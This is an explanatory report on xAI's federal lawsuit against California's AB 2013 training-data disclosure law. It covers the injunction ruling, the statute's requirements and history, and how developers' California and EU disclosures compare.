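# xAI's lawsuit against California's AI training data disclosure law (X.AI LLC v. Bonta)

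## What xAI sued over and where the case stands

*X.AI LLC v. Bonta* is a federal lawsuit over Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a California law on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a user's prompt. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers that offer generative AI systems to Californians to post documentation about their training data on their websites, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve listed topics. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, argues that this requirement violates the US Constitution. It asked a federal judge to block the law while the case ran, and the judge refused in March 2026. The appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular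 AI, 2026) found no published decision as of 28 November.

Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023. The company gave Grok-1 a limited public release that November and had reached Grok-4 by July 2025. It became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX during 2026, and its name now varies in press coverage. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) calls it "SpaceX's xAI" and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* calls it "SpaceXAI", while the court papers still use X.AI LLC. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in his official capacity. It wants a declaration that AB 2013 is unconstitutional and a permanent bar on enforcing it against xAI, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

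### How developers use training data

A model like Grok learns from examples in datasets. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) defines datasets broadly, as collections of stored information used to develop and train AI systems. A dataset could be a spreadsheet of addresses, or the notes, photos and voicemails on a phone.

Suppose a developer wants a model that is good at American law. It can download court opinions from official court websites, as any rival can. It might also use a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, or assemble a private collection of lawyers' briefs. (xAI gives these sources as examples.) Engineers then clean the data by deleting duplicate opinions and incomplete documents. Because a model can only process numbers, software converts the remaining text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words,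 characters or phrases.

Training itself starts with pre-training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token across a huge quantity of text, and the training software adjusts it to improve its predictions. xAI says this takes thousands of graphics processors and weeks of computing. The result is a foundation model, which can continue almost any text but may give chaotic answers. Engineers then fine-tune it on a smaller, higher-quality dataset, such as legal questions that lawyers have paired with good answers. Some of the training material may be synthetic data, which is generated by a computer instead of a person. For example, our developer could have an existing AI model write thousands of practice questions to reduce what it pays lawyers.

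xAI's case depends on the choices a developer makes along the way. Everybody has the court websites. If rivals learned that one developer had also collected the briefs, they could go and collect them too, and the developer's advantage would shrink. xAI makes the same argument about how much data it uses and how it cleans that data.

### Three claims, and how far each one reaches

xAI first claims that details about its datasets are trade secrets, and therefore property, which California would be taking without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. It also claims that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak about its products. Finally, it claims that the law is too vague to give developers the fair notice that due process guarantees, because they cannot tell from the text which datasets they must describe or in how much detail.

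How much xAI has to prove depends partly on whether it challenges the law in general (a facial challenge) or only the law's application to xAI (an as-applied challenge). Facial challenges are usually very hard to win because, under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the challenger ordinarily has to show that the law would be invalid in every application. The standard is somewhat easier to meet in free speech cases, where a challenger can succeed by showing that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones (*Moody v. NetChoice*, 2024). In an as-applied challenge, the challenger argues only from its own situation, but it needs facts to support its argument, and a win would not necessarily free other developers from the law.

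In its motion, xAI brought its taking and speech claims against the law as applied to itself, and its vagueness claim against the law both as applied and on its face. District Judge Jesus Bernal, who has the case, nevertheless wrote that xAI had "been clear that it is presenting an as-applied, not facial, challenge." The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes this part of his order. As a result of that reading, Bernal declined to decide xAI's question of whether a developer must make disclosures about systems that it licenses from others, or that others built and it merely optimized, because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems.

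### From the complaint to the appeal

The district court dates below come from PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Most of the appeal dates come from *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that supports the law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | xAI files its complaint in the federal court for the Central District of California |
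| 30 December 2025 | xAI posts a limited notice about its training data |
| 1 January 2026 | AB 2013 takes effect |
| 16 January | xAI asks for a preliminary injunction |
| 2 February | California files its opposition; xAI replies a week later |
| 23 February | Bernal hears argument and asks the state for a further filing |
| 27 February | California submits that filing; xAI responds on 2 March |
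| 4 March | Bernal denies the injunction |
| 17 March | The appeal begins in the Ninth Circuit as No. 26-1591 |
| Mid-May | xAI files its opening brief |
| 15 July | California files its response |
| 22 July | Deadline for amicus briefs, written arguments from people outside the case |
| 4 September | xAI files its reply |
| 18 November | The Ninth Circuit hears oral argument |

Some reports, including Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), date the order to Thursday 5 March, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported it the evening before.

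The extra filings after the February hearing concerned a preliminary question, whether xAI had standing to sue in federal court. Standing requires an actual or threatened injury that the defendant's conduct causes and a court order could remedy. California argued that xAI lacked standing. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026), xAI complained in early March that the state, in answering the judge's order, still had not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law. Bernal found that xAI had standing. PPC Land reported that the threat of enforcement was credible because xAI had published a limited notice and evidently wanted to disclose no more, and California would not rule out acting against it. The suit could go ahead, but xAI still had to justify stopping the law before trial.

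### What a preliminary injunction requires

A preliminary injunction is a court order that, in a case like this one, stops the state from enforcing a law before the court has decided whether the law is valid. The judge has to act on an early and incomplete record, and the order holds back a statute that elected legislators passed. Courts therefore treat the remedy as exceptional. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the party asking for it has to show four things:

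1. It is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning on the legal claims themselves.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favors it.
4. The injunction is in the public interest.

When the government is the defendant, courts usually treat the last two together, since the government's interest is supposed to be the public's.

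xAI had a fairly natural argument on irreparable harm. Once a competitor has read a trade secret, no judgment can make it secret again. The company added that losing a constitutional right counts as irreparable harm however briefly the loss lasts, and that it had no hope of recovering what it would spend on locating, cataloguing and summarizing years of datasets. But much of this assumes that xAI is right about the Constitution. If AB 2013 does not reach any trade secrets, complying with it destroys none. In constitutional cases the likelihood of success therefore tends to settle the whole request, and Bernal treated it as a threshold that xAI had to cross.

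He found that xAI had not met that standard on any of its three claims, though the speech claim came closest. On the taking claim, he faulted the company for its "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry," as quoted by Bloomberg Law. xAI had explained at length why a developer's datasets might be valuable secrets but said too little about its own. He thought the record was too thin to find that xAI would probably win on vagueness.

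### Why a "distinct possibility" was not enough

On the speech claim, Bernal concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but not a likelihood. That decided the motion, because the ordinary test requires a plaintiff to show that it will probably win.

xAI fell short mostly because evidence was missing. In March, Bernal could not tell whether high-level summaries are of little use to consumers making important decisions, whether the law requires more than transparency needs, or whether California has good reasons for it beyond satisfying curiosity. He thought litigation might answer these questions.

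It is debatable which side that uncertainty should have counted against. Bernal applied *Central Hudson*, an intermediate First Amendment test that requires the state to justify its law. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that the burdens of proof at the injunction stage follow the burdens at trial. On that reasoning, gaps in the evidence about whether AB 2013 helps consumers should count against California, at least once xAI has shown that the law compels protected speech. But Bernal saw some support for the state in the record, writing that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. That supports the state's claim to a substantial interest, but it does less to show that the law goes no further than necessary, the question he left most open.

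The Ninth Circuit also has a second route to an injunction that suits cases like this one. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), the court held that a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions going to the merits" can still get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor and it meets the other two requirements. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that it will probably win. In *Republic of the Philippines v. Marcos* (1988), the court referred to a "fair chance" of success, which sounds much like a distinct possibility.

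xAI built its January motion on the ordinary test. The company described its burden as "a substantial likelihood of success on the merits" and argued under a heading to the same effect. *Cottrell* does not appear in the motion's table of authorities. Bernal's reasoning on the speech claim likewise turns on likelihood. It is not obvious that the easier merits standard would have rescued xAI, because it comes with a harder showing on hardship. xAI could say that disclosure is permanent while a delay in enforcement is not. California could answer, as its lawyers do on appeal according to Popular AI, that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The hardship argument would then run into the weakness that had already sunk the taking claim, that xAI said so little about its own data.

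### What the denial left undecided

The March order was a practical win for California because AB 2013 stayed in force, and the state's Department of Justice called it a "key win," according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). But Bernal did not endorse the law's constitutionality and held only that xAI had not met a demanding standard for emergency relief, as the law firm Jones Walker explained in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026). MLex therefore overstated the ruling when its July summary of a brief supporting California described it as "upholding" the law.

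A judge who denies a preliminary injunction is predicting the outcome of the case, and later evidence can prove that prediction wrong. The Supreme Court said in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that findings at this stage do not bind the court at trial. xAI could still present facts about its own datasets, or evidence of how consumers use the summaries, and win on any of its three claims. California could also strengthen its case.

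Bernal has paused the district court case until the Ninth Circuit decides whether to grant xAI temporary relief, so the evidence he found missing in March will have to wait. xAI told the appeals court that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*).

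## What AB 2013 requires

All three of xAI's claims depend on how much AB 2013 makes a developer reveal. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), the enacted text, is less than three pages long and adds two sections to the state's Civil Code. Section 3110 defines the main terms. Section 3111 requires developers to publish information about their training data, lists the twelve topics it must cover and sets out the exemptions.

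### Who has to publish, and about what

The law defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for members of the public to use. That includes individuals, partnerships and government agencies as well as corporations. The definition excludes a company that builds a tool only for its affiliates (roughly, other companies in the same corporate group) or for a hospital's medical staff, because neither group counts as members of the public.

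The duty to publish covers only generative AI, meaning AI that can generate synthetic content, such as text, images, video and audio, that "emulates the structure and ..." of its training data. Chatbots and image generators clearly qualify, but Netflix's recommendation software does not, because it predicts what viewers will like and creates nothing new. Legislative staff used Netflix to explain the difference in an analysis collected in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), a record of the bill's versions, votes and supporters.

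A "substantial modification" is a new version, release or other update that materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. Retraining and fine-tuning can both count, so companies that adapt someone else's model can become developers under the law. For example, a startup that fine-tunes a freely available model on tax questions and offers it to Californians must publish a summary if the fine-tuning makes the model materially better at tax. Marc Martin, a partner at the law firm Perkins Coie, warned that the law may affect businesses that specialize in retraining existing models.

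According to the staff analysis legislators received just before the final vote, amendments had limited the duty to a system's original developers, even if someone else later fine-tuned it. The enacted definition doesn't fit that description, and California courts generally turn to such analyses only when the text is unclear. A better reading is that each developer must describe only the data it used, since section 3111 refers to data "used by the developer" for training. The startup would then describe its tax questions and leave the rest to the company that built the model. But the summary has to cover datasets "used in the development" of the system, and that phrase isn't limited to the developer's own data. xAI raised a version of this question, which Bernal declined to decide.

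The bill also defines "train" more broadly than ordinary usage, to include testing and validating a system, so the duty covers data that never changes the model. For example, if the developer of our legal model wrote 500 private exam questions to check the model's answers, it would have to account for those too. In April 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) acknowledged that testing and validating were "not fundamental to 'training'" and suggested dealing with them elsewhere in the bill, but the legislature kept them in the definition.

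### When a summary is due

By 1 January 2026, developers had to post documentation on their own websites for systems, free or paid, released since the start of 2022. From that date on, they must post documentation before making a new system or a substantial modification publicly available to Californians. They don't have to file anything with the state.

The 2022 cutoff means the law covers training data that developers chose before the law existed. xAI released Grok-1 about ten months before Newsom signed the bill, and had chosen the model's training data before that. Sokhansanj pointed out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026) that this could help xAI's takings claim, because a company that collected data before 2024 had less reason to expect that it would have to describe that data.

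### The twelve topics

The high-level summary must cover these topics:

| Topic | What the developer has to post | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | The sources or owners of the datasets | Description |
| 2. Purpose | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | Description |
| 3. Size | The number of data points, with general ranges allowed and estimates for datasets that keep changing | Figure or range |
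| 4. Types of data | The types of labels if the data has labels, and its general characteristics if not | Description |
| 5. Intellectual property | Whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain | One or the other |
| 6. Purchase or license | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Yes or no |
| 7. Personal information | Whether the datasets include any | Yes or no |
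| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Whether the datasets include any | Yes or no |
| 9. Cleaning | Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and why | Yes or no, plus the purpose |
| 10. Collection period | When the data was collected, and whether collection is continuing | Dates |
| 11. First use | When the developer first used the datasets in development | Dates |
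| 12. Synthetic data | Whether development used synthetic data, with an explanation if the developer wants to add one | Yes or no |

Readers may learn very little from the short answers. Copyright protects almost all recent writing automatically, so any developer that trains on the open web will have to give the same answer on topic 5. The law also refers to "the datasets" rather than to each dataset, so a developer with hundreds of them can plausibly post one yes about personal information without identifying which ones contain it.

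Topics 7 and 8 use definitions from California's consumer privacy law. Personal information is information that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or household, and aggregate consumer information describes a group, with individual identities removed. But personal information excludes publicly available information, including information that a business reasonably believes people have made public themselves. On a literal reading, a developer could train on millions of web pages full of names and still answer no on topic 7, if all the names were public in this sense.

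The descriptive topics are the ones on which a developer could reveal something useful to rivals. A rival would learn a lot if our legal developer honestly answered topic 1 with "court websites and a private collection of lawyers' briefs," but almost nothing if it disclosed that some of its data was under copyright. Size and cleaning raise similar problems for xAI, though the law allows ranges for size and requires developers to state only the purpose of any cleaning, not the method.

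The twelve topics are also a minimum, because the phrase "including, but not limited to" introduces the list. Nearly the same words appear earlier in section 3111, where the high-level summary is only one part of the required documentation. The law doesn't describe what else might be required. It also doesn't define "high-level," "dataset" or "data point," and xAI bases its vagueness claim on these missing definitions.

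### The exemptions

Developers don't have to publish anything about three kinds of generative AI systems:

- systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity
- systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace
- systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to a federal entity

"Security and integrity" is another term from the privacy law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), it covers detecting incidents that compromise personal information, resisting fraud and other malicious or illegal acts, and protecting people's physical safety. AB 2013 extends the term beyond businesses to any developer or user.

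These exemptions are narrow. A bank's fraud detector might qualify if it has no other use, but a general chatbot would not qualify just because the bank's fraud team uses it. A company also can't exempt a public chatbot by selling it to the Pentagon as well. In its First Amendment claim, xAI argues that the exemptions make AB 2013 content-based, meaning that it treats speech differently depending on its subject.

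### What the law leaves out

AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. Martin called this omission unusual and predicted that it would make compliance difficult. A year later, California passed SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information but, according to Sokhansanj, lets them redact trade secrets. Under AB 2013, a developer that wants to protect a secret has to argue that a high-level summary does not require disclosing it.

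The law has no size threshold either. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home and puts it online for Californians has the same duty as OpenAI. Popular AI notes that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have no general exemption. By contrast, California's AI Transparency Act, a separate law about identifying AI-generated content, requires detection tools only from companies whose systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026).

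Finally, AB 2013 contains no penalties and names no agency to enforce it.

### How California could enforce it

The Assembly committee expected enforcement to go through California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another law as unfair competition, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). A company that offers a chatbot in California without the required summary would be violating AB 2013, and the attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers could sue it under the UCL.

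A court could order the developer to publish a proper summary and return any money it obtained through the violation. It could also impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If the developer intentionally disobeyed the order, the maximum would rise to $6,000 per violation, and each further day of disobedience would count as a separate violation.

The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which no court has decided for AB 2013, so a developer can't easily work out its risk in advance. If a missing summary is a single violation, the penalty is trivial for a company like xAI. But in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a false advertising case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation per victim. Under that approach, the developer of a chatbot with a million Californian users could in theory face $2.5 billion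 in penalties. A judge would be very unlikely to impose that much for a missing summary, because the UCL requires courts to consider how serious and willful the conduct was and what the defendant can afford.

Private lawsuits are harder to bring. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and even those who win can't collect damages or civil penalties under the UCL. An illustrator who only wants to know what Grok trained on probably couldn't show such a loss. A subscriber might do better by arguing that they wouldn't have paid for the product had they seen the summary. The business groups that opposed the bill wanted it to expressly rule out private suits, but the committee considered this unnecessary. As the deadline approached, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit still warned clients about private litigation in *Countdown to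 Jan. 1, 2026*.

AB 2013 counts state and local agencies as developers, but California appeals courts have held that public bodies can't be sued under the Unfair Competition Law because they aren't "persons" under that law. An agency that ignored its duty to publish might therefore face no penalty.

The state has planned for some enforcement. The governor's proposed budget for 2025–26 gave the Department of Justice one position and $340,000 for AB 2013, falling to $329,000 a year afterward, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025). The money was to come from a fund of UCL penalties, which the agenda projected would hold $361.8 million at the end of 2025–26. Legislators had passed AB 2013 as a bill with no cost to the state. The legislature's budget analyst noticed this mismatch in five of the department's requests, and the department attributed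 it to timing. One position is not much for a law that covers every public generative AI system in California, which suggests that the state planned to pursue only a few cases. Sokhansanj found that, as of January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor started an enforcement action.

### How the bill changed in the legislature

Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, introduced AB 2013 on 31 January 2024. She argued that consumers' confidence in AI had not grown as fast as companies' use of it, and that many people had valid questions about how developers made these systems. She said information about training data would help people decide whether to trust a system, compare it with its competitors or compensate for its weaknesses.

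Her supporters wanted disclosure for other reasons. The Concept Art Association, which represents artists, wanted people to know how AI companies were taking and selling their data. The California Labor Federation worried about systems that make decisions about hiring and performance. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, hoped disclosure would expose datasets collected illegally or unethically. These aims help explain the list of topics. For example, the date on which a developer first used a dataset might be very useful to a copyright owner preparing a lawsuit, but it is hard to see how it would help someone choose a chatbot.

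Oakland Privacy also argued that the summaries could be highly technical if they were for engineers, but that the law would need to address format if they were for the public. Otherwise, it feared, the documents would be "virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer." The final law has no rules on format.

Amendments first expanded the bill and later narrowed it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), as Irwin introduced it, covered all AI but required much less information about each dataset, mainly its source, its categories of data, when the developer collected and used it, and whether it was bought or licensed. Amendments in April added most of the other topics, including personal information, cleaning and the number of data points. The April version would also have required developers to provide sample values from every dataset.

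Trade secrets came up almost immediately. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition that included bankers, insurers and technology companies, said that developers compete partly through their choice of data and that the bill failed to protect it, though the coalition didn't think the sponsors intended this. In response, the Assembly committee proposed an amendment that replaced a description of "each dataset" with a "high-level summary" of the datasets. It reasoned that even if no single detail was proprietary, competitors could combine the details to work out exactly what data a developer had used.

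California can fairly cite this as evidence that legislators chose the term "high-level" to keep secrets out of the summaries. However, the amendment addressed a narrower problem than the one xAI describes. The committee worried about many details in combination, while xAI says a single fact, such as the name of an unusual source, can be valuable on its own. Sources remained first on the list, and legislators knew about the objection but didn't add an exception.

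The Senate narrowed the bill further. Its June and August amendments:

- limited it to generative AI released since 2022
- allowed ranges for the number of data points
- replaced sample values with general types of data
- changed a description of any cleaning to whether there was any, and why
- dropped the date on which a developer last used a dataset
- added the aircraft and national security exemptions

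One change made the bill stricter. The June version let developers of systems available before 2025 rely on information "reasonably available" to them and, if they found nothing, explain how they had searched. The August version removed this allowance. A developer with poor records from 2022 therefore has no express excuse, although the committee had recognized in April that developers of existing systems might not know when they first used a particular dataset.

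The amendments seem to have won over most of the opposition. The bill passed the Assembly 56–8 in May, when it still covered all AI. In August the Senate approved it with no votes against, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 75–0. The Senate's list of opponents had fallen from eleven organizations in June to three technology industry groups: Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association. The last still objected to the exposure of trade secrets. In late September, the Transparency Coalition (2024) and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA were among the groups that urged Newsom to sign the bill, which he did on 28 September.

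### Changes since 2024

The legislature has made one small change to the text. In July 2025 it passed AB 1170, an annual bill that tidies up California's codes and can't contain anything substantive, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1170 (Dixon)*. The bill corrected "including, but not be limited to" to "including, but not limited to" in the opening of section 3111, as a comparison of the original with AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* shows. The 2026 tidying bill also makes only nonsubstantive changes, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1433* (2026).

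AB 2713, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, does not affect AB 2013. It amends the AI Transparency Act's rules for large online platforms, which will have to show users where AI-generated content came from. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* confuses the two laws, mistakenly attributing AB 2013's section 3111 to the AI Transparency Act. AB 412 concerns copyrighted training material. Its April 2025 draft, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), proposed adding a new part to the Civil Code alongside AB 2013, without changing sections 3110 and 3111.

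## What xAI and other developers have published

xAI published its training data summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued and two days before the deadline. The summary doesn't have a page of its own. It takes up the last pages of the company's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, in which xAI (2025) explains how it manages risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. Someone curious about Grok's training data would have to know to look there.

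Other developers also met the deadline. The *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) from Inflection AI, a smaller developer of language models, is dated 22 December. Law firms gave conflicting accounts of whether Google posted documentation by 1 January. Davis+Gilbert listed it among the companies that did, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. But in mid-January, Goodwin's alert *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) discussed only OpenAI and Anthropic and noted a lack of documentation from other developers. Goodwin had missed Inflection's statement, so it may also have missed Google's.

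Goodwin also expected smaller developers to copy the larger ones' approach. If they do, the first few notices could become the practical standard for how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, at least until California objects.

### Three notices compared

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is less than 300 words long and covers all the company's systems at once. Anthropic's notice is longer and addresses the topics under separate headings. Anthropic's answers in the table come from Goodwin and from Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, a critical essay that quotes much of the notice.

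| Topic | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public internet data, data that third parties produced for xAI, data from users (except for Grok 1) or contractors, and internal data | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, human trainers and researchers | Public web pages that its crawler collects, data from commercial providers, and data from users and human evaluators |
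| Size | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens |
| Intellectual property | Public domain data, and data xAI has "the necessary rights to use" | Some data may be under copyright and some is in the public domain | Some data may be subject to other people's rights and some is in the public domain |
| Personal information | May be present incidentally | May be present, though OpenAI tries to reduce it | May be present incidentally in web data |
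| Collection dates | Since March 2023, and continuing | Since about 2018, and continuing | Vary by model, with a pointer to each model's documentation |
| First use | Approximate month when training began for each of eight models | 2021 | No dates |
| Cleaning | Yes, to prepare data for each stage of training | Yes, to improve performance and accuracy | Yes, including tools that obscure sensitive data |
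| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

xAI wrote one short paragraph for each of the twelve topics, in the order in which the law lists them. Its fourth paragraph should describe the types of data, but it repeats the list of sources word for word and then mentions some training techniques. Nowhere in the notice does xAI mention text, images or video.

xAI's answer on intellectual property has a similar gap. The law asks whether the datasets include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent. xAI answers that it has the rights it needs, "including because certain datasets were purchased or licensed." The word "including" leaves room for other grounds, such as fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. A reader therefore can't tell whether xAI trained on copyrighted work without asking the owners. OpenAI and Anthropic at least acknowledge that some of their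 data may belong to other people.

xAI gives more detail about dates than its competitors. Its list of training start dates runs from around August 2023 for Grok 1 to around May 2025 for Grok 4.1. However, the law requires developers to disclose when they first used the datasets, and a model's training date doesn't show which datasets were new. OpenAI gives only one date, 2021, which is harder to interpret. It released GPT-3 in 2020, so the 2021 date presumably refers only to systems recent enough for the law to cover.

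### What a reader can learn

According to their notices, all three companies train on public web data, data from other businesses, data from their own users and synthetic data. OpenAI also tells users in its notice that they can opt out of having their content used for training, which is probably the most practical information in any of the three notices.

The companies are much less definite about personal information. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include it, and all three say theirs may. The question may be hard to answer partly because the legal definition excludes much public information. But Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, argues that the law requires a company to investigate and then answer. Anthropic wrote that its datasets may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in what it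 collected, which would be true of any dataset.

Johnston also found problems with Anthropic's figures and dates. The notice put the size of Anthropic's datasets in the "billions", which is probably too low by a factor of thousands, since Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The notice referred readers to each model's documentation for the collection period, but Johnston found none in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model. An AI-text detector classified the whole notice as machine-written, but it matters more whether anyone at Anthropic checked the contents, and Johnston doubted that anyone had.

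The developers' answers about purpose read like advertising. xAI wants its models to be "maximally truth-seeking," OpenAI wants to enhance human creativity, and Inflection wants to unite emotional and raw intelligence. None of the three companies explains what a particular kind of data contributes to its product.

Suppose an illustrator has been posting drawings on her website since 2015 and wants to know whether these companies used them. She can learn from the notices that all three companies collect public web data, so they may have used her drawings. She can't learn whether they did, because none of the notices identifies a website, a dataset or an individual work. The collection dates hardly help. xAI writes that it has collected datasets since March 2023, but a dataset it downloaded that year could contain pictures that somebody else had copied from the web long before, so she couldn't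 rule xAI out even if she had taken her drawings down in 2020.

Authors have learned more from lawsuits. Litigation showed that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books from online collections, and the company agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. Johnston objects that Anthropic's notice omits both those collections and the printed books the company bought and scanned. Omitting the pirated books would breach AB 2013 only if Anthropic used them to develop a system the law covers, and the notice does not make clear whether it did.

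### A more detailed summary in Europe

The European Union has a similar law, the AI Act, which requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Unlike California, the EU supplies a form, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission calls it a "common minimal baseline." Companies must tick a size range for each type of data, answer yes or no about six kinds of sources, name large public datasets, and list the domains from which they scraped the most content. For a large company, that means the top 10 percent.

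The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The EU has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

xAI filled in the form when it released Grok 4.5. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, is five pages long. A revised version for Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August under the company's new name, as SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The two laws produced noticeably different documents:

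| Topic | xAI's California notice (December 2025) | xAI's EU summary (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Types of data | None given | Examples include scientific text, legal documents, source code, visual art, and posts, images and videos from X |
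| Web crawling | Not mentioned | xAI's own crawler, from January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Licensing | Some datasets bought or licensed | Commercial licenses for text and images, but not for audio or video |
| User data | Data from users | Conversations with Grok and data from other products, with an opt-out for X users |
| Synthetic data | Used in development | Made with xAI's own models, including Grok 4.3 |

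Our illustrator learns somewhat more from the EU summary. If she also posts her drawings on X, she can see that xAI trains on images from there and that she can opt out. She still can't find out whether xAI used any particular drawing. The July version described the pictures only as "social media images," although it already mentioned the opt-out for X users.

xAI avoided the form's most demanding questions, however. Asked to list large public datasets, it answered that its data came from public sources on the internet. Asked for the most relevant domains, it described categories such as educational repositories and government resources, and the only site it named was X, which belongs to the same company.

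The size ranges are also less informative than they look. Maynard compared the summaries of eleven models in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found six in the top range for text. Grok 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 share that range with SmolLM3-3B, a small open model with three billion parameters. The six questions about sources distinguished the companies better. Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes to all of them, while Bria, which makes image generators, reported using only licensed images. Google answered only three.

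Anthropic and OpenAI have also given Europeans details that they left out in California. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) states that its crawlers collected data from March 2024 to July 2026, the kind of date range that Johnston had looked for and not found. OpenAI's California notice covers every system in four paragraphs, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one model and its later releases.

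So these companies can say more when a form asks them narrower questions, and California has no such form.

### How outside researchers score the companies

The EU summaries have one other advantage: their common format makes them easier to grade. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, proposed a method for doing so. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, has since applied such a method to published summaries. When enforcement began in August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. It also criticized xAI for not mentioning the removal of child sexual abuse material. (xAI's summaries for Grok 4.5 describe filters for illegal content in general.)

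AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* later expanded the collection to 80 summaries and scored each for transparency and usefulness. It found that many summaries were vague, incomplete or hard to access. The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, is investigating compliance.

Nobody seems to have graded the California notices in the same way. The closest baseline is the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Alexander Wan and colleagues published that December, just before the law took effect. They scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each kind of information a company disclosed about how it built its main model, what the model could do and how people used it. For example, the index's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, quotes the company's public statements that its crawler follows website owners' instructions and does not access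 password-protected pages.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| xAI | 14 |

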